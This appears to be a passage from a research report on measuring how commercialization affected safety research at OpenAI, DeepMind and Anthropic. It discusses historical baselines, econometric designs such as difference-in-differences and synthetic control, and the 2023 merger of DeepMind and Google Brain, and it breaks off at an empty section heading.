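|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Higher, with growth following revenue | Lower, with dips before launches | A rise over time |
| Share | Above the break-even share | Below the break-even share | A fall, if the break-even share is unknown |
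| Subject matter | More work even on topics with little product value | Less work on those topics | More work on RLHF and reliability |
| Publication rate for safety research | Same or higher, to build a reputation | Lower, especially for embarrassing findings | More secrecy about capabilities |

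## Are nonprofit OpenAI and pre-2022 DeepMind fair baselines?

Anyone who claims that products raised or lowered a lab's safety research has to estimate how much the lab would have done without them. The usual baseline is the lab's own past, either OpenAI as a nonprofit (late 2015 to early 2019) or DeepMind between its sale to Google in 2014 and the end of 2021. Neither period shows how much safety research a lab without products would do today. DeepMind's is more useful because it lasted longer and the lab had enough money throughout.

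### OpenAI as a charity

In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it had no plans to help develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It was a small organization that spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, according to tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* breaks down the spending in more detail.

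| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $11.2 million | $51.5 million |
| Pay and benefits | $7.1 million (63%) | $15.4 million (30%) |
| Cloud computing | $2.3 million (21%) | $30.6 million (59%) |
| Employees | 52 | 113 |

OpenAI's spending on cloud computing rose 13-fold in two years, while its spending on pay and benefits was slightly lower in 2018 than in 2017. So OpenAI was already shifting its money from people to computing before it had any investors. Most of the computing probably went to capabilities research, since the only technical achievements listed in the 2018 filing are a robot hand and a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2. If so, safety's share of the budget was probably falling while OpenAI was still a charity, and commercialization can't fully explain any later fall.

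The filings stop being useful in 2019, when reported spending fell 94% to $3.3 million. Most of the staff had moved to a new company, OpenAI LP, which didn't have to publish its accounts. A chart based on the filings alone would suggest that OpenAI nearly shut down that year, even though Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

OpenAI's safety team dates from 2016, when the lab listed building one among the year's accomplishments (Siviq). The filings don't give its size. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides by one of its researchers, described four subteams:

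- Reflection trained AI systems by asking people questions about what they wanted.
- Clarity worked on interpretability.
- Robustness studied what could still go wrong when a system had the right objective.
- Foresight studied how neural networks improve as they get larger.

The Reflection team had seven members at the end of 2020, according to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a 2022 post by an OpenAI employee. If each of the four subteams had between four and seven people in 2019, the total was 16 to 28, or roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 100 or so people at the company. This range is a guess based on the size of one team more than a year later. It also depends on whether Foresight counts as safety research. Irving justified Foresight's work as a way to help predict when AGI might arrive, but knowing how much better a larger model will be also helps a lab decide to build one.

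Most accounts of OpenAI's early safety research focus on two papers, both written jointly with other labs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described five ways that a learning system could cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it is rewarded only for removing dirt. *Timeline of AI safety* calls the paper a landmark. Three of its six authors, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at Google Brain, and only John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Amodei joined OpenAI soon afterward (OpenAI). The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences also had six authors, two of them at OpenAI and three at DeepMind.

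By fractional authorship, OpenAI's credit for the two papers is

1/6 + 2/6 = 1/2

of a paper. It gets one paper if only the first author's employer counts, and two if any OpenAI author is enough. With so few papers in the baseline, a choice of counting rule could quadruple OpenAI's early output or cut later growth by the same factor.

### Could the nonprofit have lasted?

OpenAI stopped relying on donations because it thought they could never pay for what it wanted to build. OpenAI (2024) reports receiving $137 million in cash donations and at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts. In 2019, it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, roughly 73 times its cash donations. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, described even Microsoft's $1 billion investment as petty cash compared with OpenAI's needs.

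There is some reason to discount OpenAI's account, since the company published it while arguing for another change to its structure. The $10 billion was also the cost of building AGI, not of doing safety research. A nonprofit could have stayed small and studied the largest models other companies built.

A critic who thinks OpenAI would have done more for safety as a nonprofit has to specify how large that nonprofit would be. If it had kept the 2018 budget and spent a fifth of it on safety, that would be about $10 million a year, which a commercial lab with a $10 billion budget could match by spending 0.1% on safety. A nonprofit that spent $10 billion a year and gave safety the same fifth would provide $2 billion, which is probably more than any lab spends now. But OpenAI never found donors on anything like that scale, so a nonprofit that large may never have been possible. The smaller one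 is realistic, but almost any commercial lab would exceed its safety spending.

### The staff who founded Anthropic

Any before-and-after figure for OpenAI also has to account for the departures at the end of 2020, when some of its staff left to start Anthropic. OpenAI announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Readers of the discussion thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* compiled a longer list of departures that included Olah, policy director Jack Clark, Tom Brown, and Sam McCandlish, all of whom joined Anthropic.

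Commercialization seems to have been part of the reason Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft deal. If that is right, commercialization led to the departures and to some of the safety research that Anthropic later did.

*Common misconceptions about OpenAI* disputes the common belief that OpenAI's alignment researchers left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the Reflection team at the time of the split, none was at Anthropic in August 2022, and four were still at OpenAI. Interpretability suffered much more. Most of that work stopped after Olah, who had led it, left OpenAI, even though several members of his team stayed. His move to Anthropic helps explain why Anthropic published so many of the three labs' interpretability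 papers.

A hypothetical example shows how the split affects the arithmetic. Suppose OpenAI had 25 safety researchers in 2020, eight of them left for Anthropic, and by 2023 OpenAI had 30 and Anthropic had 40.

| Comparison | Before | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, counted from before the split | 25 | 30 | +20% |
| OpenAI, counted from after the split | 17 | 30 | +76% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 25 | 70 | +180% |

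A baseline from before the split is better for judging OpenAI's own record, because a later one would omit the loss of those eight people and count their replacements as growth. The combined row is better for judging the effect on safety research as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of products, because Anthropic's investors paid for much of the increase and some of the people Anthropic hired would have done safety research elsewhere.

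The same 2022 post has the best head count from before ChatGPT: roughly 100 researchers on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, who together made up about half of the organization. Alignment researchers were therefore about 21% of the researchers and 10% of all staff. OpenAI's leaders reviewed a draft, but so did Leike and Kokotajlo, who gave feedback and both later left as critics. The author has since become a critic too, and warned in March 2026 that many of the post's claims no longer hold.

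Kokotajlo's later figure for people working on AGI safety, before the departures of 2024, was also about 30. OpenAI was far bigger by late 2023, so 30 people were only 3.9% of its staff, down from 10% some sixteen months earlier. On these numbers, the number of people doing long-term safety research stayed flat across the release of ChatGPT, while their share of staff fell by more than half. But the two counts may not cover the same jobs. The 2022 figure includes people who worked on making OpenAI's existing products behave well, and if Kokotajlo left them out, the number doing long-term safety research rose.

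Staff have kept moving between the labs. Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, while Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind. Fortune (2025), citing data from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. The figures cover all engineers, but if safety researchers moved in a similar pattern, a comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic would count many of them twice.

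### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind had a safety group by late 2016, when Business Insider reported that it had hired Leike and Victoria Krakovna, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute. In 2017, the lab added a separate team, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to study questions such as privacy and the economic effects of automation (IBTimes UK). That team's work would count as safety research only under a broad definition.

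In 2017, DeepMind's safety group coauthored the paper on human preferences and released the *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests. Each test is a small grid in which a program can earn its reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, for example by disabling a switch that would interrupt it. DeepMind also developed recursive reward modeling, which uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems.

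No yearly head count exists for the group, but it is possible to work backward from 2024. In August of that year, leaders of DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment work put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundary. It had grown by 90% since the end of 2022, so at that point it had

30 ÷ 1.90 = 16 to 50 ÷ 1.90 = 26 people.

DeepMind had around 400 employees in about 2017, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, and many more by 2022. The estimated 26 people working on long-term safety would be only 6.5% of even the 2017 total. That estimate leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing systems, but it suggests that a lab without products on general sale could also assign only a small share of its staff to long-term safety.

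Money constrained DeepMind much less than OpenAI. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, according to its UK accounts, and Google covered its losses. That loss was more than four times the cash OpenAI raised in donations as a nonprofit. DeepMind reported its first profit, of about £44 million, for 2020, when its revenue tripled to about £826 million.

That profit would be a poor marker for the start of commercialization, because nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. If Google had agreed to pay DeepMind £100 million more for the same work, DeepMind's profit would have risen by £100 million and Alphabet's would have stayed the same. The accounts show that DeepMind's research was becoming useful inside Google, or that Google was willing to pay more for it, but they don't show how much outside customers wanted it.

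DeepMind's early years therefore can't represent a lab free of commercial ties. They are better suited to showing how much safety research a lab does when a rich owner funds it and it launches no products of its own. OpenAI's funding source and products have both changed since its nonprofit years, so either could explain a change in its safety research. DeepMind kept the same owner while demand for products grew, which makes it easier to connect a change in its safety research to products, though the models, the field and the lab's size all changed too.

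DeepMind's publication index starts only in 2023, so anyone building a baseline for its papers has to compile the earlier ones from preprints and the safety team's blog.

### Weaker systems, cheaper research

Even a perfect count of the early work would measure something different from a count today. Researchers in 2017 studied simulated robots and agents in simple grid worlds, because AI systems that could plan, lie or write working code didn't exist. The field was small enough that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) could survey it in a single paper, and the problems it listed concerned systems that nobody had built.

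Debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge is an example. Irving suspected that debate could keep even very capable systems honest if the judge reasoned well enough, but that below some threshold it would make no progress or end in disaster. He thought people might be close to that threshold, so it was important to find out which side they were on. Language models of the time couldn't hold a serious debate, and OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to run experiments with people. A lab today can run thousands of debates between models. Even if the same number of researchers worked on debate in both periods, they would be learning very different things.

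Spending on compute has changed even more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on compute and infrastructure about every seven hours as OpenAI spent on cloud computing in all of 2018. A modest share of OpenAI's 2018 spending was enough to equip a team of 20 well at the time, but the same amount would leave that team badly short of compute now. Comparisons of staff numbers before and after commercialization should therefore also compare compute per researcher, which no lab publishes for either period.

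### Other places to look for a baseline

Anthropic's own past is a poor baseline. It had no product on general sale for roughly its first two years, when it was building its safety staff from nothing. Young companies grow quickly at first and more slowly later, so its safety staff's growth could have slowed after March 2023 even if Claude had not gone on sale.

Safe Superintelligence looks more promising as a baseline because its founders set out to avoid products, but it is still a commercial company whose investors expect a return. Sutskever started it in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI to focus on safe AI, and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. By spring 2025, investors had put about $3 billion into it, more than 20 times what OpenAI raised in cash donations, so a lab can now raise large sums without selling anything.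 In November 2025, Sutskever acknowledged that the plan might change, partly because he saw value in people encountering powerful AI before it was finished.

The company had published almost no research by then, so outsiders had little to count. Even with full records, it would be a strange comparison, because its founder had left OpenAI after a dispute over how to run OpenAI, and people who join a lab like that are likely to care more about safety than the average AI researcher. If it did more safety research per person than OpenAI, either its choice of staff or its lack of products could explain the difference.

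University groups don't have that problem to the same degree, and some are old enough to have a record from before the labs sold anything. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley started in 2016. Universities are most useful for estimating how much safety research would have grown anyway, but they are a poor guide to how much safety research a frontier lab would do, because they can't train frontier models and much of their early work was on other problems. When Juric and colleagues searched for safety research up to 2019, the journal with the most technical articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords. Reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, was one of the smaller topics.

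Older corporate laboratories offer a longer history. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that scientists at large companies in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to value the companies' research less, while the value of their patents held steady. The economists thought a change in publishing habits was unlikely to be the main cause. Companies still wanted the results of science but were less willing to pay for it themselves.

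Färber and Tampakis point to studies showing that companies became more prominent at the main AI conferences, at least at first, while apparently publishing less in other disciplines. So we can't assume that AI labs followed the general decline in corporate publishing.

The reasons for the decline may carry over better. In a 2021 study of corporate publications and patents, Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found that companies do more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when their rivals' inventions do. If the same is true of safety research, work that improves a lab's own products, such as RLHF, should grow, and work that helps everyone equally, such as interpretability, should grow less. This prediction might fail for a lab whose leaders want rivals to copy its safety methods, since the benefit to rivals is then a reason to do the research. Anthropic claims to be such a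 lab, and its many interpretability papers fit the claim.

### Which baseline supports what

The table ranks the candidates by how much they could contribute to an estimate of the effect of products.

| Baseline | Who paid | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. DeepMind, 2014–2021 | Google | The level and share of safety research at a well-funded lab without products on general sale |
| 2. University groups | Grants and donations | How fast safety research grew for reasons that affected everyone |
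| 3. OpenAI, 2016–2018 | Donors | Which topics a lab chose before it had customers, and how it split a small budget |
| 4. Older corporate laboratories | Parent companies | Predictions about which kinds of research survive |
| 5. Anthropic, 2021–2022 | Investors | The starting point of its own growth |
| 6. Safe Superintelligence | Investors | Whether a lab can raise billions without a product |

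The order would change if the question were whether outside investment, rather than products, affects safety research. OpenAI's nonprofit years would then come first, because they are the only period in which one of the three labs depended mainly on donors. But three years of data from a lab of about 100 people could reveal only a very large effect.

DeepMind's lead also depends on data that nobody has published. A dated list of its safety papers from 2016 to 2022, with the number of DeepMind authors on each, would show whether its safety output was already rising before ChatGPT and roughly how many people produced it. Most of the papers are public, so a small team could probably compile the list in a few weeks.

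## Which research designs could identify the effect of commercialization?

Measuring the effect of commercialization requires estimating what safety research a lab would have done without commercializing. Economists have standard designs for this, but all of them have problems when applied to commercialization and the labs' safety research. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied any of them to this question.

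### Comparing a lab with its own past

The simplest design is a before-and-after comparison. If a lab's output rose from 10 safety papers per year before its first product to 20 per year two years later, the estimated effect is 10 papers per year. That is correct only if output would otherwise have stayed at 10. If it had already been rising by 3 papers a year, it would have reached 16 anyway, and the estimate falls to 4.

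Extending an old trend in this way can produce large errors. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured how far listings of mathematics papers on arXiv in early and mid-2026 exceeded their trend from before ChatGPT. The excess was 36.8% when the trend line started in 2018 and 62.1% when it started in 2020, because a small difference in slope adds up over several years. A single lab's trend would be harder to estimate, since a lab publishes perhaps ten safety papers a year and this study had thousands of papers a month.

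### Subtracting a comparison group

Difference-in-differences adds a group that the event didn't affect and subtracts its change:

effect = (treated group after − treated group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

"Treated" means affected by the event. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. If the insured share of the population rose by 8 percentage points in those states and by 3 points elsewhere, the estimated effect is 5 points.

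The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, even if they started at different levels. It also assumes no spillover and no anticipation (nobody reacted before the event).

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the unit of measurement. Roth and colleagues point out that trends that are parallel in absolute numbers generally won't be parallel in percentages. This matters a lot here because the labs are much smaller than the rest of the field. The three labs' safety papers rose from 22 in 2023 to 38 in 2025. The table compares that rise with two of the field-wide counts.

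| Comparison group | 2023 | 2025 | Labs' change minus the group's | Labs' growth ÷ the group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences | 101 | 744 | −627 papers | 0.23 |
| "Responsible AI" papers at six conferences | 992 | 1,521 | −513 papers | 1.13 |

Subtracting the comparison group's growth in number of papers from the labs' growth is meaningless, since three labs could hardly have added 500 papers. The labs published 77% fewer or 13% more safety papers than they would have if their output had grown at the comparison group's rate, depending on which papers count as safety. Neither figure is an estimate of the effect of commercialization, because OpenAI had been selling products since 2020.

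ChatGPT's release affected universities as well as labs. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares two groups of institutions before and after the release, but cautions that its result doesn't measure the effect of using ChatGPT, partly because both groups had access to it.

### Checking the years before the event

An event study repeats the comparison for each period before and after a dated event and plots the results. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, describes the estimates for the earlier periods as a kind of placebo test. They should be close to zero because the event hadn't happened yet. If the gap between a lab and the universities was already widening three years before the lab's first product, the product probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

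Passing this test doesn't prove that commercialization caused a later divergence. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from other economists, in which boys and girls grow at similar rates until about age 13 and then diverge in height. Boys have their bar mitzvahs at that age, but the bar mitzvahs don't cause the difference.

The test can also fail to detect a real difference in trends when the data are noisy. Roth and colleagues describe a simple case in which a steady difference that the test would detect only half the time also produces a false effect half the time, ten times the usual 5% rate. With only a handful of papers a year, an event study of a single lab would fail to detect all but very large differences. The longest-running count also has no years before OpenAI's first products to test.

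### Building a comparison from several groups

When no single comparison group is a good match, a weighted average of several, called a synthetic control, may be better. Abadie (2021) illustrates the method with the effect of German reunification in 1990 on West Germany's income per person. The comparison is a weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%). The weights make the average resemble West Germany before reunification, and any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

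As a check, researchers also fitted the mix as if reunification had happened in 1980. It still tracked West Germany through the 1980s, and a gap opened only around 1990.

Nee and colleagues used the same method on arXiv, comparing mathematics with a mix of 18 other subject archives. The mix followed mathematics closely through 2025, but in 2026 mathematics was 11.9% above it. Extending mathematics' own trend from 2018 gave an estimate about three times as large, 36.8%, because it didn't account for the rapid growth in other subjects.

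A frontier lab is much harder to match using synthetic control. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 100%, so a mix can never exceed its largest member, and no mix of universities can match a frontier lab's computing power or spending. Researchers can match growth rates instead of levels, but Abadie warns that this fails when growth depends on size, as it probably does for a young company. He advises against using the method if no mix fits. Other frontier labs would fit better, but they have commercialized too.

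*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) successfully used a version of synthetic control to study the effect of the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a neural network trained on graphics chips did unexpectedly well at recognizing images. It compared 10 AI conferences with 47 in other parts of computer science and estimated that, after the contest, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they would have otherwise. Firms could hardly have prepared for the surprising result, and the data went back to 2000. The same design would be harder to apply to the labs' commercialization, which was planned, affected only a few organizations and has much less data from before it.

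### An event that the labs planned

OpenAI commercialized in steps between 2019 and 2022, and the other labs followed on different dates. Economists call this staggered timing. It can make the results of a standard regression misleading, because the regression may use labs that have already commercialized as a comparison for a lab that is commercializing now.

Suppose Lab A started selling products in 2020 and Lab B in 2023. Between 2022 and 2024, products add 4 safety papers a year at Lab B. At Lab A, the effect of its earlier launch is still growing and adds another 6. Subtracting A's change from B's gives −2, so products seem to have reduced safety research even though they increased it at both labs. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) surveys newer methods that deal with effects that change over time. One solution is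 to compare a lab only with labs that haven't started selling yet, but hardly any were left after 2023.

Labs could also prepare for commercialization by hiring safety staff or moving researchers to product work before they launch a product. A comparison that starts at the launch would then count part of the effect as baseline. Abadie suggests moving the assumed date back to before anyone could have reacted, which does little harm if the new date is too early. For OpenAI, moving it to the start of 2018 would leave only two full years of earlier data.

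Labs choose whether to commercialize, which is a more serious problem than timing. Difference-in-differences still works if labs that do a lot of safety research are more likely to commercialize, because the method allows for different starting levels. It fails if the reason for commercializing would have changed the lab's research anyway. OpenAI sought investors because it needed computing power, and that need would probably have shifted its money toward training large models even if donors had paid. A university without the same plans can't show how large that shift would have been.

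The labs' products also affected universities, as the earlier example of spillover showed. Abadie describes this as a problem well beyond AI, because the most similar comparison groups are often the ones the event is most likely to affect. A university group that studies language models is similar to the labs but exposed to spillover, while a chemistry department avoids spillover but is too different to be a useful comparison.

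### Too few labs

Even with perfect data, researchers would have to rule out luck. A common way to do so after a synthetic control study is a permutation test. Suppose one of five labs commercializes. The researcher estimates the effect on that lab, then pretends in turn that each of the other four was the one that commercialized, and ranks the five results. The p-value is the fraction of labs with a result at least as large as the real one. If commercialization did nothing and any of the five was equally likely to be chosen, the real lab would still come first one time in five, so

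smallest possible p-value = 1 ÷ number of labs = 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2

Researchers usually require a p-value of 0.05 or less, which no effect, however large, could reach with five labs. *A Method of Moments Approach to Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Controls* (2023) gives the minimum as 19 comparison units. Even in the arXiv study, where mathematics ranked first among 15 usable archives, the p-value was too high at 1/15, or 0.067.

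*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) introduces a test that leaves out two units at a time, which produces many more results to compare. The test gives finer p-values and often fewer false alarms. But with five labs and a 0.05 threshold, it guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1 in 5.

When only one lab in a comparison was affected, an ordinary statistical test can give a small p-value, but that p-value is likely to be wrong because data from one lab can't show how much labs like it normally vary. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) simulated an event that had no effect on one treated unit and compared that unit with 100 others. A standard test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%.

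Treating all three labs as affected provides limited help. One test reverses the signs of the labs' estimated effects in every possible combination and checks how unusual the actual combination is. Three labs have eight combinations, and the all-positive and all-negative ones are equally extreme, so the p-value can't be below 2/8, or 0.25. Alvarez and colleagues say a test of this kind needs at least six treated units to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

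Such a small study would have little chance of detecting an effect of commercialization, so a high p-value wouldn't show that there was none.

### When secrecy is part of the effect

All of these designs need something to measure, and the obvious candidate is papers. Because the number of papers equals research done times the publication rate, a comparison of papers measures both at once. If the comparison group's publication rate stays the same, then in relative terms

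effect on papers = effect on research × effect on publication rate

If selling products changes how much a lab publishes, the two effects may point in opposite directions, as in these invented cases:

| What products do | Research | Publication rate | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for more research but encourage secrecy | × 1.5 | × 0.6 | × 0.9 |
| Divert researchers but encourage publicity | × 0.8 | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |

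In the first case, research grows by half while papers fall by 10%. In the second, research falls by a fifth while papers rise by a fifth. Paper counts would give the wrong sign in both cases, even with a perfect comparison group and a thousand labs, because more data can't separate a change in research from a change in publication that starts at the same time. Using the lab's own capabilities papers as the comparison group would probably make the estimate worse, since labs have more reason to hide that work.

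There is some evidence that AI labs became more secretive when they began selling products. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights and training procedures secret from GPT-3 onward. Sutskever argued that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but other observers noted that the change came as models became economically useful. This evidence is about secrecy around models, so it only suggests what happened to safety research.

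*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024. The share could have fallen because universities published more, but company secrecy is plausibly part of the reason. Ahmed and Wahed also measured research by counting papers, which was more reasonable in years when companies published freely. Anyone who repeated their study for the years after ChatGPT could easily mistake secrecy for a decline in research.

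### More credible designs

Because there are few labs to compare, one option is to study individual researchers instead. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) did this for a different event, Meta's release of its LLaMA model. It compared language-model researchers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of people who contributed to non-AI projects. The study explicitly makes no strong causal claims, partly because of limits in its data and design, and it treats GitHub activity only as a proxy for research.

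If a thousand researchers work at a lab when it starts selling products, they all go through the same event, so statistically they are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Studying individual researchers works better when their exposure to commercialization differs within a lab. For example, a lab might move one safety team under a product manager and leave a similar team in the research division.

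Product launches offer more variation, because a lab has many of them. Suppose a researcher had weekly records of how safety staff spent their time and found that long-term research fell before at least 10 of 12 launches. If falls and rises were equally likely and the launches independent, that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Overlapping launches would weaken the result. The study would also measure only the short-term disruption from each launch, not any safety research that the revenue later paid for.

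A study could also follow safety researchers who left universities for a lab and compare their work with that of colleagues who stayed. But people who move aren't typical. Färber and Tampakis cite evidence that AI researchers whose work has more impact are more likely to leave universities for industry. Comparing each person with their own earlier record removes fixed differences in ability, but companies may still recruit people whose careers are just taking off. Moves among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are less useful because all three now sell products. In either case, a researcher's publication rules change on the day of the move, so secrecy would again distort paper counts.

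Internal compute records would avoid that problem. A lab could list how much computing power each project used each quarter, including unpublished projects. People who didn't know the launch dates could label each project as safety or capabilities research. The number of labs to compare would stay the same, but combining the records with launch dates could show whether safety projects lose computing power when a product is due. Outsiders would need the lab's cooperation, and a lab that expected an unflattering answer might refuse.

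Until such records are available, a range is more defensible than a single number. If the number of papers fell by 10% relative to a good comparison group, and the share of research that was published fell by between 0% and 50%, then the amount of research could have changed by anything from a 10% fall (0.9 ÷ 1 = 0.9) to an 80% rise (0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8).

A similar calculation can allow for trends that aren't quite parallel. Roth and colleagues describe a method that limits the error after the event to some multiple of the largest difference in trends seen before it. Suppose the estimated effect is 10 extra papers in the first year, and the lab's yearly change had previously differed from the universities' by at most 4. If the error after launch is no larger than that, the true effect is between 6 and 14. If it could be twice as large, the range is 2 to 18. The effect could be zero or negative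 only if the error were at least 2.5 times the largest earlier difference. Allowing for chance would widen these ranges. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) gives a range that allows for anticipation, assuming that early reactions are a limited fraction of the full effect and are smaller the longer before the event they occur.

Roth and colleagues also describe using two comparison groups whose trends probably lie above and below the one the treated group would have followed without treatment. The two conference counts could be those groups. If the labs' safety papers would otherwise have grown faster than "responsible AI" papers but more slowly than the narrower safety papers, then whatever set the labs apart between 2023 and 2025 changed their published output by between −77% and +13%. The effect could therefore have been negative or positive. Applying the labs' definition of safety research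 to university papers would probably narrow the range.

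## What does the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain show?

Google's merger of DeepMind and Google Brain on April 20, 2023 was close to a natural experiment, because it pushed DeepMind's researchers toward products on a known date without changing the lab's owner. But the published counts can't show how the merger affected safety research, because it also changed who belonged to the lab, and the Future of Life Institute's yearly counts for each lab begin less than four months before it. Staffing figures suggest that the team working on long-term safety grew afterward.

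### Two groups become one

Google was under pressure from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than five months earlier. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. According to Google DeepMind, Hassabis told staff that they needed to work with "greater speed" and simplify how they made decisions. A vice president of product joined his leadership team. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained that Google wanted its most important AI projects to start with a series of powerful models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. The first, Gemini, came out that December.

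Both groups had done safety research before the merger. DeepMind had a long-term safety team, probably with 16 to 26 members at the end of 2022. DeepMind also studied harms from products in use. In 2021, its researchers published a survey of language model risks, which Strauss and colleagues cite as a widely used classification of six kinds of harm. Google Brain's researchers had cowritten *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and worked on interpretability and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

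Google Research, the division that included Brain, also had a group studying AI ethics. One of its leaders, Timnit Gebru, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. So two years before ChatGPT was released, Google was already in conflict with its own researchers over what they could publish.

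The merger moved Brain into Google DeepMind but left responsible AI in Google Research, under a different executive. Google reversed that decision a year later. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google Research's Responsible AI teams would move to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety group.

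Google was also restructuring its Responsible Innovation team, a small group outside both research labs that had been its main internal ethics watchdog. The team had lost its leader, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

The lab created its own larger safety organization, AI Safety and Alignment, in early 2024. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported that the organization combined existing teams with new hires and covered both current problems, such as misinformation, and the safety of AGI. Anca Dragan led it while splitting her time with her job as a Berkeley professor. She told TechCrunch that its aims included helping models understand human values, recognize what they don't know and resist attacks. According to Shah, Farquhar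 and Dragan, the organization's AGI safety team was the lab's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk. Another team trained the current Gemini models to behave safely.

Product work kept moving into the lab too. In the April 2024 reorganization, Pichai also moved Google Research's remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind. The team behind the Gemini app followed that October, apparently to speed up Google's AI work, according to The Decoder. In January 2025, Google added the teams that make its AI tools for outside developers.

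In August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of the lab, as he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Pichai wanted to "accelerate all this work" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California.

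Later that month, news emerged that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of the lab and into global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported concerns inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks in new models. Staff also worried about losing access, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

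### Why the merger looks like a good test

Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind kept the same source of funding as it turned toward products. The pressure to do so also came from outside, since neither DeepMind nor Brain controlled when OpenAI released ChatGPT. An earlier change in DeepMind's safety research is therefore less likely to have led to the merger.

Product pressure did not begin neatly at the merger, though. Google had already opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, and Hassabis told staff that the company's AI leaders had been coordinating their work "over recent months". If researchers had already begun switching to product work in January, a comparison that starts in April would include part of the effect in its baseline. Product pressure also kept rising after the merger, as the app and developer teams arrived, so the period after it was not uniform.

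Besides changing product pressure, the merger gave researchers new managers and colleagues, and combining two large groups is disruptive in itself. In June 2024, Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees and described growing pains in the combined lab, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. A safety project might have stalled because its researchers had to work on Gemini, or because two teams took six months to agree on who was in charge, and counts of papers and staff would look the same in either case.

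### When the definition of the lab changes

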